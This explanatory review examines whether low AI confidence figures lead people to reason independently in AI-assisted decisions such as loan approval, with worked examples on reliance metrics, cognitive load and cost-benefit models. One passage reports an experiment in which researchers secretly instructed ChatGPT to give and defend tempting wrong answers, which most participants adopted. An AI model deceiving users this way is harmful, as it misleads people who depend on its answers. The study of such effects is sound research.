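# Mental effort in AI-assisted decisions, and whether low AI confidence makes people reason for themselves

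## What are AI confidence, reliance and cognitive load?

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI gives a recommendation and a person makes the final choice. Doctors work this way with software that reads scans, and lenders with software that estimates credit risk. Steyvers and Kumar, in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, hope that in lending the AI will draw quickly on large amounts of data while the person spots the sensitive cases. Researchers who study such decisions usually record how accurate people are and how often they follow the AI, but seldom how hard they have to think.

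Suppose a loan officer is reviewing an application that lists the applicant's income, the sum requested, the repayment period, the credit history and a few other details. Below these, the software displays the recommendation "accept" and, next to it, "confidence: 38%". The officer can accept or reject the loan. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) gave a similar task to 288 people online, most of whom received AI advice. They hypothesized that low AI confidence would make the decision more taxing, because people could no longer rely on the AI and would have to reason through the case themselves.

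### Where the 38% comes from

AI confidence is the AI's estimate, displayed as a number or in words, of how likely its recommendation is to be right. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) describes the usual ways to compute it. Many classifiers (programs that sort cases into categories) already calculate a probability for each category to reach an answer, and that probability can serve as the confidence estimate. With an ensemble, a set of models that all answer the same question, engineers can use the amount of disagreement among the models. There is still no settled method for large language models. Researchers look at the probabilities the model gave to the words it produced, or they sample several answers and compare them.

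Cau and Spano used a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees (100 in this case). They measured the forest's uncertainty with Shannon entropy, kept the part that comes from the model's limited knowledge (roughly, from disagreement among the trees), and converted it into a confidence score from 0% to 100%. Scores ranged from 9% to 43% for the low-confidence applications and from 68% to 85% for the high-confidence ones.

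A program that picks the more likely of two answers must give its pick at least a 50% chance, so a score of 9% or 38% cannot be the probability that the recommendation is right. If it were, an officer who saw "accept, 38%" would do better to reject. The scores make more sense as a ranking of recommendations from less to more doubtful, though participants who saw a percentage sign may well have read it as the chance of being right.

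Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of recommendations that turn out right. If an AI makes 200 recommendations with 70% confidence and 140 are right, it is well calibrated at that level; if only 110 are right, it is overconfident. Engineers can often fix poor calibration after training by applying a correcting function to the raw probabilities. Cau and Spano tried several such corrections, but these mostly made calibration slightly worse, so they left the forest's probabilities uncorrected, with an average gap of about 6 percentage points between stated probability and actual success. They checked the calibration of these probabilities, but participants saw the entropy score. Cau and Spano list the uncalibrated confidence estimates among the study's limitations.

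A well-calibrated confidence figure is not always useful. An AI that is right on 80% of applications and displays "80%" on every one is perfectly calibrated, but the officer learns nothing about which recommendations to doubt. For that, the figure has to be higher when the AI is right than when it is wrong, a property Li and Steyvers call metacognitive sensitivity. One way they measure it is the chance that a randomly chosen right recommendation has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means the figures are uninformative, and 1 means they separate right from wrong completely. They point out that improving metacognitive sensitivity usually requires changing the model or its training, whereas a correction applied afterwards can often fix calibration.

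### Following the AI, rightly and wrongly

Reliance means following the AI's recommendation in the final decision. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, distinguish this behaviour from trust, which is an attitude. A customer can distrust a bank adviser and still conclude that taking the advice is the best option available. Overreliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting the AI when it is right. Steyvers and Kumar describe experiments in which people's reliance varied with their own confidence, the AI's confidence and the AI's overall performance.

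Reliance is hard to observe. If the officer accepts the loan as the AI recommended, the recommendation may have settled the decision, or the officer may have been going to accept anyway. In a one-stage procedure, the person sees the case and the AI's advice together and answers once, so the researcher cannot tell these possibilities apart. In a two-stage procedure, the person answers alone, then sees the advice and may change the answer. This helps only when the first answer and the advice differ. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, researchers cannot infer reliance when the two agree, because the person may just hold the same opinion as the AI.

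Schemmer and colleagues therefore built two measures out of the disagreements:

- **Relative AI reliance** = (cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person ended right) ÷ (all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right)
- **Relative self-reliance** = (cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person ended right) ÷ (all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong)

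Both run from 0 to 1, and someone who always knew whom to believe would score 1 on each.

Suppose two officers, Ana and Ben, work through the same 40 applications in two stages and give the same first answers. Their first answers match the AI's on 20 applications (16 correct, 4 wrong), and they keep those answers. On another 12, they are wrong and the AI is right. On the remaining 8, they are right and the AI is wrong. Ana switches to the AI's answer on 6 of the 12 and keeps her own on 6 of the 8. Ben switches on 3 of the 12 and keeps his own on 3 of the 8.

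| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to the AI's answer, out of 20 disagreements | 8 | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | 6/12 = 0.50 | 3/12 = 0.25 |
| Relative self-reliance | 6/8 = 0.75 | 3/8 = 0.375 |
| Right at first, out of 40 | 24 | 24 |
| Right in the end, out of 40 | 28 | 22 |

Many studies report a "switch fraction", which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. This fraction is 0.4 for both officers, even though the advice helped Ana and harmed Ben.

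The two relative measures have to be read together, as some of Schemmer and colleagues' own data illustrate. They asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, and those who received advice without an explanation scored about 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.72 on relative self-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues took the high self-reliance as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice, which seems generous. With only two possible answers, these scores mean that people switched from a wrong answer to right advice 30% of the time and from a right answer to wrong advice 28% of the time. Switching about equally often in both cases looks more like a general reluctance to change their minds (a response bias) than skill at spotting errors. Their accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

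Researchers also define overreliance in different ways. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that 10 of them counted every wrong recommendation the person ended up following. Another 10 used Schemmer and colleagues' scheme, which counts only cases where the person started out right and then switched to the AI's wrong answer. The other two sorted outcomes by whether the AI's influence had helped or harmed. The first two definitions give very different rates for Ana. The AI was wrong on 12 applications, and Ana's final answer matched it on 6, so her rate under the first definition is 50%. Schemmer and colleagues' scheme includes only the 8 of those applications that she first judged correctly. She switched to the AI's answer on 2 of them, a rate of 25%.

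When a task has more than two possible answers, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong. The two formulas leave such cases out. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applied the two-stage procedure to advice from language models. For a set of law-school admission questions, it counted a switch from one wrong answer to another as overreliance. Such a switch doesn't lower the person's accuracy. The paper's reason was that the person would have learned more by working on the question unaided, which is a judgment about thinking rather than accuracy.

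### Load, effort and reasoning

Cognitive load is the demand a task places on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and combine information while they think. The concept comes from the psychologist John Sweller's research on learning and problem solving in the 1980s. His theory divides cognitive load by its source.

Intrinsic load comes from the material itself. *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* explains that it grows with the number of elements a person must process at the same time because they are logically related. A list of chemical symbols, an example from *What does germane load mean?*, has a low intrinsic load because a learner can take the symbols one at a time. A loan application has a higher one because the officer must compare the applicant's income with the sum requested and the years of repayment, keeping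 all three in mind at once. Experience reduces the load because an officer who has seen thousands of applications may take in "steady earner, modest loan" as a single element.

Extraneous load comes from how the material is presented. If the software puts the AI's explanation on a separate screen, the officer must carry figures from one screen to the other, and that work doesn't help the officer judge whether the applicant will repay. Total load is the sum of intrinsic and extraneous load, according to *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory*. Theorists once treated germane load as a separate load, but the newer definition makes it the working memory a person devotes to the intrinsic part, so it adds nothing to the total.

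The theory suggests that a rise in the loan officer's load would be hard to interpret. Changing the figure from 80% to 38% does not change the application. If the officer now finds the same application more taxing, they could be working through details they would otherwise have skipped. They could also be puzzling over the figure itself, for example what 38% means or why the software recommends acceptance at all.

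The demand of a task is distinct from the mental effort a person spends on it, and both are distinct from independent reasoning, which is working out an answer from the evidence in the case rather than from the AI's recommendation. The three often occur together, but not always. A loan officer who finds an application bewildering may give up and click "accept" because the AI recommends it, spending little effort on a demanding task. Another may spend two minutes wondering whether the software is any good and whether the bank will blame them for overruling it, which takes effort but involves little thought about the applicant's finances. An experienced officer may notice a recent default and reject the loan in seconds, reasoning from the evidence with very little effort.

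Researchers often treat mental demand and mental effort as the same thing. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025), for example, defines cognitive load as the mental effort required to process information and complete tasks. Raees and Papangelis explain "mental demand" in much the same way. This is harmless for many purposes, but it matters for Cau and Spano, who measured cognitive load by asking people to rate each application from "very easy" to "very difficult". That rating records how demanding the task felt, so the officer who gave up and the one who worked through every detail could both answer "very difficult".

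### The hypothesis

Cau and Spano told participants that the AI had a fairly high accuracy of about 83%, and expected the confidence figure to act as a tiebreaker against this background. High confidence would make people more likely to follow the recommendation. Low confidence, they suggest, may bring a higher cognitive load, "forcing them to reason independently rather than blindly following the AI's prediction". Their formal hypotheses order the causes slightly differently: low confidence may encourage people to think independently, which increases their load. This version is easier to understand, since it is not obvious why a feeling of difficulty should force anyone to reason.

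On either wording the hypothesis contains two claims:

1. Low AI confidence raises the user's cognitive load.
2. The added load is independent reasoning.

Cau and Spano made a formal prediction only for the claim about load. They expected people to report a lower load when AI confidence was high than when it was low, and participants' ratings supported this. They did not measure reasoning directly, only whether people agreed with the AI, and disagreement is weak evidence that someone reasoned for themselves. A loan officer who rejects an application after seeing "accept, 38%" may have weighed it carefully, or may have taken 38% to mean "probably wrong" and chosen the opposite.

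Cau and Spano used a one-stage design, and they acknowledge that this may limit how well anyone can separate independent reasoning from reliance on the advice. They suggest two-stage designs as a clearer alternative, and 20 of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review used one. But participants in a two-stage design must answer before they see the AI's confidence, so they have already had to form their own view. The design can therefore show whether low confidence makes people reconsider, but not whether it would have prompted them to reason for themselves if they hadn't had to answer first.

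## Why is users' mental effort rarely measured?

Cau and Spano write that studies of AI-assisted decisions "rarely evaluate users' cognitive load during task performance", and later call the subject underexplored. Both times they cite Steyvers and Kumar, who argue more broadly that researchers evaluate AI assistance with simple metrics, such as overall accuracy and decision time, which give "only a limited view of the decision-making process". Steyvers and Kumar want researchers to work out what it means for an AI to be truly helpful, and they expect progress to come partly from cognitive models, which infer people's beliefs and strategies from their choices. But they don't count how many studies measured cognitive load, and they limit their own review to performance. They discuss load mainly as a constraint on design, because too much information can overwhelm the user.

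The claim that researchers rarely measure load therefore needs other support, and three reviews provide some.

### How many studies recorded load

In *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021) surveyed more than 80 papers (their abstract says more than 100), mostly from 2018 to 2021, and listed which papers used each measure. They listed eight under mental demand, effort or workload. In a ninth, researchers asked participants how difficult the task was, much as Cau and Spano did.

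Buschmeyer, Zenner and Hatfield (2024), in *Effectiveness of AI-based decision support systems in work environment*, reviewed 44 experiments with professionals, mostly doctors. They asked whether AI support relieves the experts who use it, and their search terms included "stress", "mental" and words ending in "load". Only five experiments recorded workload, with a total of 43 participants out of 2,034 in the whole review. The reviewers concluded that the effect on load was unclear because there was so little research.

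The third review is by Raees and Papangelis, who found that 5 of their 22 reliance experiments asked about mental demand or task load.

| Review | Studies | Recorded accuracy | Recorded time | Recorded load or effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues | more than 80 | at least 27 | 17 | 8 |
| Buschmeyer and colleagues | 44 | 16* | 14* | 5 |
| Raees and Papangelis | 22 | 16 | none listed | 5 |

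*This is out of the 39 experiments that compared working with and without AI. Many of the others measured performance in other ways, such as the share of diseased patients a doctor identified.

Roughly one in ten studies in the first two reviews recorded mental load, as did a little under one in four in the third. Most of these figures come from counting entries in the reviews' tables, so they miss any study whose load measure the reviewers did not note.

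Testing Cau and Spano's hypothesis requires measuring both load and reliance in the same people, which studies do even more rarely. In the tables of Lai and colleagues, 28 papers have a behavioural measure of reliance, such as the share of recommendations people accepted. The only one that also measured load is a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues on cognitive forcing (designs that make people think before they accept advice).

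Five out of 22 and one out of 28 aren't directly comparable, because Raees and Papangelis included only experiments that distinguished appropriate from inappropriate reliance. Six of the 28 earlier papers did that, and one of those six recorded load. One in six is similar to five in 22, and the numbers are too small to show a trend.

### Why so few

The best-documented reason is that researchers cared more about other things. Lai and colleagues write that the focus on decision quality reflects "a deep value of the field", which puts good outcomes ahead of decision-makers' experience. They suggest that interest in explanation methods also shaped what researchers measured. Someone who has built a new way to explain an AI's recommendations will want to know whether people understand the AI better and trust it more. Five years later, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) similarly say in *The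 Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* that earlier work had concentrated on perceptions, trust and performance, which left open whether designs that improve these also demand more of the user.

A second likely reason is that many of the experiments take place online, though this is an inference that none of the three reviews makes. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were laypeople or crowd workers, who do small paid tasks over the internet. The average experiment had about 309 participants. Asking about effort after every case makes the session longer, and bored participants may start clicking through. Researchers also can't easily fit that many people with sensors at home.

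Still, the format can't be the whole explanation. Software can log how long each decision takes without asking the participant anything, yet decision time is not among the measures that Raees and Papangelis list. Five of their experiments also asked about participants' general attitude to technology, as many as asked about mental demand. This again suggests that researchers left out effort more from lack of interest than from lack of space.

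Third, researchers often treat effort as a cost to reduce. There is plenty of evidence that they think this way:

- Buschmeyer and colleagues describe lower cognitive load as one of the purposes of AI support.
- Lai and colleagues put mental demand in the same category as satisfaction with the task, as its reverse.
- Wolczynski and colleagues define "cognitive burden" as the recurring cost of processing AI advice and reconciling it with one's own judgment, and expect it to make people less receptive to advice.

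On this view, a tool is badly designed if a loan officer puts a lot of effort into weighing its recommendation to accept with 38% confidence, but for Cau and Spano that effort may be a sign that the officer has started to think.

It is less clear that seeing effort as a burden has discouraged researchers from measuring it. A burden is worth measuring, and Wolczynski and colleagues did so. This view may have had more influence on when researchers ask about effort. Lai and colleagues found that questions about satisfaction and mental demand typically came in a survey at the end of the study. A single rating for a whole session can show that a system was tiring to use, but not whether people thought harder about the applications on which the AI was unsure.

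Some researchers design their systems to encourage users to make more effort, but Raees and Papangelis complain that studies of such designs "barely measure how users engage" with them.

The last reason is the lack of an agreed measure. Lai and colleagues found that researchers often wrote their own survey questions, seldom tested whether these measured what they were supposed to, and often didn't publish them. Medicine has a similar problem, even though a standard questionnaire exists, the NASA Task Load Index. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI* (Bang, 2026) reviewed 21 studies that used validated scales of workload or burnout. Sixteen used the NASA questionnaire or one derived from it, but some asked all six questions and others only three or four. The review excluded two large studies of AI note-taking software, one with 7,260 participants,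 because they used their own surveys.

The lack of an agreed measure of mental effort doesn't explain very well why so few studies measure it, though it does make their results hard to compare. Researchers have no agreed measure of trust either. Lai and colleagues found measures ranging from a single question to scales with several dimensions, yet 15 of the papers they reviewed asked people how much they trusted the AI.

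### Two officers with the same results

Suppose two loan officers, Clara and Dan, each judge the same 40 applications while seeing an AI's advice, which is wrong on six of them. Both officers overrule the AI on the same four applications, the four on which it is least confident. The AI is wrong on three of those four.

Clara and Dan therefore have identical results. Each makes the right decision on 36 of the 40 applications, following 3 of the 6 wrong recommendations and rejecting 1 of the 34 right ones, so their overreliance and underreliance are the same. A researcher would also find that both agreed with the AI less often when its confidence was low.

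Suppose Clara and Dan both review loan applications with AI recommendations, and their accuracy and reliance on the AI are the same. Clara reads every file and compares the applicant's income with the loan and the repayment period. Dan reads none of them. He rejects the recommendation whenever the AI's confidence is below 20% and otherwise accepts it. Only Clara reasons independently, but a study that measured just accuracy and reliance would miss this difference. Even a rough record of effort, such as the seconds each spent on a file, would probably reveal it.

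The difference would matter if the bank started lending to a new kind of customer. Suppose the AI is still right on 34 applications out of 40, but its confidence figures are no longer related to its mistakes. Dan's four rejections now fall at random on right and wrong recommendations, so on average he will make about 31 correct decisions, three fewer than if the bank had followed the AI every time. Clara's method doesn't depend on the figures, so she should do about as well as before, provided she can still spot the AI's mistakes in the files.

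Even before the change, Dan was adding very little, because the software could have applied his 20% rule by itself. He was also getting no practice at judging applications. Raees and Papangelis note that studies rarely check whether people who overrely on AI lose their skills.

Clara's method is tiring. She may read 40 applications carefully in the morning and then start skimming in the afternoon. An experiment with eight applications, like Cau and Spano's, would be too short to show this. If the bank sees only accuracy and reliance, it won't know that Dan needs to read the files or that Clara may need a lighter caseload.

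### Is load still understudied?

Researchers have become more interested in cognitive load since 2024. Of the 21 studies in Bang's review, 19 date from 2024 or 2025, as do four of the five experiments Raees and Papangelis found that recorded load. *Engaging with AI* (2025) discusses load alongside accuracy and reliance in diabetes management. Outside medicine, *Precision Proactivity* (2025) is about measuring load in real AI-assisted work, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) recorded load in AI-assisted writing.

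Much of the new medical research has little to do with recommendations, though. Of the 21 studies in Bang's review, 13 are about software that drafts doctors' notes, in the hope of reducing paperwork. Only three are about decision support, and another three are about AI that helps with medical images. Bang is particularly interested in "verification burden", the work of checking what an AI has produced, which is close to what Cau and Spano mean by people reasoning for themselves. None of the studies measured it with a validated scale, and Bang calls the demands of supervising clinical AI understudied.

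Cau and Spano could fairly say that earlier research rarely measured users' mental effort, although the paper they cited doesn't establish it. "Rarely" is now too strong for AI-assisted work in general, but it still seems right for studies that record both load and reliance on each case while the AI's confidence varies, as their hypothesis requires. In the survey by Lai and colleagues, 12 papers showed users a confidence score or probability. Four of those also recorded mental demand, workload or difficulty, and only one of the four, the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, recorded reliance as well. The four may not have compared load at high and low confidence, since a single rating at the end of a session would have counted as recording it. Cau and Spano did make that comparison, using a rating after each application.

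## Why might low confidence make people reason for themselves?

Several theories suggest that a loan officer who sees "accept, confidence: 38%" will think harder than one who sees "accept, confidence: 80%". Most are older than Cau and Spano's hypothesis, and psychologists developed some of them long before AI advice was common. They explain the extra thinking differently, and not all of them predict that the officer will reason independently.

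### Doubt makes checking more valuable

People who supervise an automated system cannot look at everything. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) summarises theories of supervisory monitoring, according to which people look at the information they expect to be most useful for their goals. Reading the file will seldom change an officer's decision if the software is right nine times out of ten, but it is much more likely to uncover a mistake if the software is right only six times out of ten. A low confidence figure should therefore lead the officer back to the file.

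*Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) makes a related argument about how to divide a fixed amount of time among many cases. People who see an AI's answer tend to anchor on it, meaning that they start from it and need time to move away. Under the paper's assumptions, the best policy is to spend as much time as possible on the cases with low AI confidence and as little as possible on the rest. This policy requires only a ranking of recommendations from more to less doubtful, so it could work even with scores like Cau and Spano's, which are not true probabilities. But in this model the system sets the time for each case, and people left to themselves may not spend extra thought where it would help most.

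Thinking also takes effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) propose that people weigh this effort, perhaps without noticing, against what they stand to gain. They can rely on the AI, check its answer or do the task alone, and they tend to choose whichever seems to offer the best balance. In five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI while the researchers varied the pay and the difficulty of the mazes and explanations. People followed wrong advice less often when a right answer earned more money.

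None of the five experiments varied the AI's confidence, but the theory predicts that more people will choose to think for themselves when the AI shows low confidence, because relying on it becomes less attractive while thinking takes no more effort than before.

### When does reasoning pay?

Suppose a right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. An officer who follows the AI is right with probability *c*, at no effort. An officer who reasons alone is right with probability *h*, at a cost of *k* on the same scale. Following is then worth *c* and reasoning is worth *h* − *k*, so reasoning pays when

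*h* − *c* > *k*.

Elena, an experienced officer, is right 80% of the time on her own (*h* = 0.8). Subtracting 0.05 for the effort of reasoning leaves 0.75, so she should follow the AI only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. At 90% she should follow it, and at 60% she should reason for herself. Cau and Spano expect this behaviour.

Felix is new and is right only 55% of the time on his own. Reasoning takes him the same effort, so it is worth 0.50 after subtracting that effort, and he should follow the AI in both cases. With two possible answers, an AI that reports its confidence honestly never gives a figure below 50%, so at this level of effort Felix should never work alone. Higher stakes would make the effort matter less, but even if reasoning took no effort, he should work alone only when the AI's confidence was below 55%.

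Independent reasoning is therefore not always the better response to doubt. If a designer gets everyone to think for themselves when the AI is 60% confident, Felix will make more mistakes, though the bank may accept them in order to train him.

Officers can also check the AI's answer without starting from scratch. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, include this option in a formal model. Their worker catches some share of the AI's mistakes, which grows with the effort spent on checking, and redoes the task after catching one. On the scale used here, the gain from checking, compared with simply following, is

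(1 − *c*) × (share of mistakes caught) × (*h* − *k*) − (cost of checking).

The first term is the AI's chance of being wrong, so checking is worth more when the AI is less reliable, as the monitoring theories suggest. Suppose that Elena and Felix can each catch half of the AI's mistakes at a cost of 0.04:

| | Follow | Check | Reason alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elena, AI 90% likely to be right | 0.900 | 0.898 | 0.750 | Follow |
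| Elena, AI 60% likely to be right | 0.600 | 0.710 | 0.750 | Reason alone |
| Felix, AI 90% likely to be right | 0.900 | 0.885 | 0.500 | Follow |
| Felix, AI 60% likely to be right | 0.600 | 0.660 | 0.500 | Check |

Both officers will now probably work harder when the AI's confidence is low. Elena is likely to start with the evidence, and Felix with the recommendation, looking for something wrong with it. If they rated their mental load, both ratings might go up.

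The model optimistically assumes that Felix never mistakes right advice for wrong. If he misjudged more than one in five of the right recommendations made with 60% confidence, and redid those applications too, he would lose more than he gained by checking.

The example also assumes that Elena is equally accurate on every application. If the AI is unsure about an application because it is hard, she may find it hard too. If her accuracy on such cases fell to 60%, reasoning alone would be worth 0.55, and she would do better to follow advice that is 60% likely to be right. Huang and colleagues cite evidence that workers rely more on AI for harder and less predictable tasks, even when the AI is less accurate on them.

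Their model also predicts that behaviour changes suddenly. A tiny difference in workers' ability to catch mistakes can determine whether they check carefully or not at all. Confidence has a similar effect. If Elena can only follow the AI or reason alone, she should follow at 76% and reason at 74%, and her effort should be the same at 74% as at 60%. Across many officers with different abilities, these jumps would look like a gradual rise. An experiment that compares only "low" and "high" confidence would not show whether each person's effort rises suddenly or gradually.

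But people may misjudge how much effort reasoning takes. Collins, Jurafsky and Hawkins (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, studied simple tasks such as arithmetic and spell-checking in three experiments with 2,691 people. Participants often used AI when it saved no meaningful time or effort, and they overestimated how much it saved. Using it once also made them more likely to use it again. If Elena puts the effort of reasoning at 0.25 when it is really 0.05, she will follow the AI at 60% confidence and do worse than if she had reasoned for herself.

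### People have to guess how good they are

Elena and Felix can make the right choice only if they know how accurate they are. In practice, people go by how confident they feel. Research on advice-taking treats the decision as a comparison between a person's own confidence and the adviser's.

There is good evidence that people adopt an AI's answer less often when they are more confident in their own. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) includes an exploratory analysis of an experiment with visual puzzles, in which participants answered before they saw the AI's prediction. They adopted the AI's answer 82% of the time when their confidence in their own answer was 1 out of 5, and 36% of the time when it was 5. The relationship held after the researchers accounted for whether the person and the AI were right.

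People can make this comparison well. Steyvers and Kumar report that in one set of experiments, people's strategies for using AI advice were close to the best possible. But the comparison can go wrong when people misjudge their own accuracy. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are You Really Sure?* that overconfident people may dismiss right advice, while underconfident people may follow wrong advice. If Felix thinks he is as good as Elena, he will reason alone when he sees a figure of 60%, and he will be right 55% of the time instead of 60%. When Ma and colleagues helped people judge their own accuracy better, underreliance fell but overreliance did not.

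People can compare their own confidence with the AI's without reasoning about the case, though. An officer may glance at an application, feel fairly sure that it should be rejected, see that the AI recommends accepting it with 38% confidence, and go with the first impression. The officer has then relied less on the AI but has hardly thought about the application.

*Progressing the Development of a Collaborative Metareasoning Framework* describes a theory in which people continually monitor, in the background, how sure they are, and this can change how much effort they spend. If the AI's low confidence makes the officer less sure, the officer should therefore think more.

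But the figure may not have that effect. When the AI disagrees with the officer, low confidence makes the disagreement easier to dismiss. A disagreeing AI that is 95% confident is more unsettling than one that is 55% confident, and might prompt more thought. When the AI agrees, low confidence could make the officer doubt a view they would otherwise have held comfortably. On this theory, the effect of low confidence should depend on whether the AI's recommendation matches the officer's first impression. Cau and Spano did not distinguish between these cases in their hypothesis, and their one-stage design did not record first impressions.

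### A warning can interrupt a habit

The cost-benefit theories assume that people make a fresh choice on every case, even if unconsciously. Dual-process theory, which does not assume this, distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking and holds that people mostly rely on the fast kind. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) attributes one version to the psychologist Jonathan Evans, in which people begin to analyse a problem only when they detect conflict or uncertainty.

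In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) apply the theory to AI advice. They argue that analysing each recommendation takes effort, so people rarely do it and instead form general rules about when to follow the AI. An officer who has seen a run of good recommendations may click "accept" whenever the AI recommends it. A confidence figure of 38% could interrupt this habit by giving the officer a reason to doubt that the usual rule applies.

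It is doubtful that a number on the screen interrupts people enough to make them reason for themselves, since an officer can ignore "38%". Buçinca and colleagues tested a design that displayed the AI's confidence only when it was unsure, much like a warning. They classed it with the ordinary designs they expected cognitive forcing to beat. Their cognitive forcing designs made people wait 30 seconds, answer first or click to see the advice.

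People can also respond to a low-confidence warning out of habit. Dan's rule of rejecting any recommendation with less than 20% confidence takes hardly more thought than accepting every recommendation. People will probably get used to a low figure sooner if it appears on every second application than if it appears once a week. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest testing whether people respond differently when low confidence is rare.

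### What else people might do

Pilots have reported following a rule of this sort. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, had 30 flight instructors each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only how reliable the system was overall. The others saw a continually updated display of its confidence and had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, many of these pilots reported that they simply disagreed with the system whenever its confidence was low.

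Rejecting low-confidence advice made sense for that system, which was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and only 25% of the time when it was low. With two possible answers, rejecting advice that is right 25% of the time gives the right answer 75% of the time. In the loan example, this is worth 0.75 and takes no effort. Elena's careful reasoning is worth the same once her effort is counted. The rule would have worked poorly in Tatasciore and colleagues' own experiment, where low-confidence advice was right 60% of the time.

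The pilots' improvement is therefore weak evidence that doubt made them think. Those who saw the confidence display were also more likely to reverse their first response to icing when that response wasn't working, which suggests they were doing more than applying a rule. They may have been watching the aircraft more closely, or reversed their response because the display changed.

Cau and Spano's scores could have led people to behave the same way. Taken literally, a score of 38% means that rejecting the AI's advice is right 62% of the time. Felix would therefore expect to do better by following this rule than by reasoning, and only Elena would have a reason to read the file.

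Some people will see the low confidence figure and follow the advice anyway. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, 238 people answered seven trick questions, each with a tempting wrong answer, and could consult ChatGPT. On randomly chosen questions, the researchers had secretly instructed it to give the tempting answer and defend it. People who consulted it on those questions adopted the wrong answer about 80% of the time. The chatbot sounded confident throughout, so the experiment does not show what people do with doubtful advice, but it gives an idea of how strong a habit a warning has to overcome.

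An officer may also follow doubtful advice because other information seems more reliable. Cau and Spano cite Rechkemmer and Yin, who suggested, based on an experiment about speed dating, that people treat an AI's overall accuracy as a fact and its confidence as only an estimate. A participant in Cau and Spano's study who gave more weight to the AI's stated accuracy of about 83% than to its confidence of 38% would have had little reason to stop and think. For someone in Felix's position, following the advice may also be the best choice.

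Finally, an officer may put the effort into reconciling the advice with their own view. Wolczynski and colleagues measured something close to this with three statements, including "It was difficult to assess when to rely on the AI" and "Understanding the AI was mentally demanding." Some of this effort may lead the officer back to the evidence, but an officer could strongly agree with both statements without having compared the applicant's income with the loan.

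### Telling the responses apart

These responses should produce different patterns in the data. The table below compares each one with what the same person does when the AI's confidence is high, assuming they follow most advice in that case. Sensitivity is how well a person tells right advice from wrong advice, separate from any general tendency to accept or reject advice.

| Response to low confidence | Decision time | Reported load | Acceptance of right advice | Rejection of wrong advice | Sensitivity |
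|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning from the case | Longer | Higher | Somewhat lower | Higher | Higher, if the person can judge the case |
| Rejecting by rule | About the same | About the same | Much lower | Much higher | Unchanged |
| Following anyway | About the same | About the same | Unchanged | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Reconciling the advice with one's own view | Longer | Higher | Could fall or stay the same | Could rise or stay the same | Little change, unless the person goes back to the evidence |

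Suppose 60 of 100 low-confidence recommendations are right and 40 are wrong. If Elena reasons through all of them and is right 80% of the time whether or not the AI is, she accepts 48 of the right recommendations and rejects 32 of the wrong ones. Another officer, who rejects half of them at random, accepts 30 of the right ones and rejects 20 of the wrong ones. Both accept less right advice and reject more wrong advice than someone who follows every recommendation. But only Elena shows sensitivity, because she accepts 80% of the right recommendations and 20% of the wrong ones, while the other officer accepts 50% of each.

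Researchers have to make this comparison among the low-confidence cases alone. If they pool all the cases, an officer who accepts every high-confidence recommendation and rejects every low-confidence one will look discerning, even though the officer is only following the AI's confidence figures. Signal detection analysis, a standard way to separate sensitivity from a general tendency to accept or reject, has the same limitation if researchers pool the cases.

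Low sensitivity doesn't prove that someone wasn't reasoning. Even if Felix worked through the same 100 applications as carefully as he could, he would accept 55% of the right recommendations and 45% of the wrong ones, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. His decision time and reported load would show that he made an effort, but not that he put it into the applications.

Most experiments also report averages over many people, who may respond in different ways. Suppose half of the officers puzzle over the AI's figure and then follow the advice, while the other half reject it by rule. On average, decisions will take longer, reported load will rise, and people will accept correct advice less often and reject wrong advice more often. Independent reasoning should change all four measures in the same directions, but none of these officers has worked out an answer from the file.

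## What did the loan-approval experiment find?

Most of the 288 people in Cau and Spano's experiment knew little about lending. On average, they rated their familiarity with loan approval at 1.8 on a scale from 1 (no experience) to 5 (highly experienced). Cau and Spano recruited them through Prolific, a website for paid research, and divided them into six groups. One group judged loan applications without AI. A second saw the AI's recommendation, its confidence and its overall accuracy of about 83%. Each of the other four saw all of this plus one type of explanation: three similar past applications, a bar chart of how much each detail had influenced the AI, an "if-then" rule, or three altered versions of the application (counterfactuals) that would have changed the AI's answer.

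Everyone practised on eight applications and learned the correct answer after each one. They then judged eight more without feedback, with a bonus of 12 pence for each correct decision. After each of these decisions, they rated its difficulty from 1 to 7, which was the study's measure of cognitive load.

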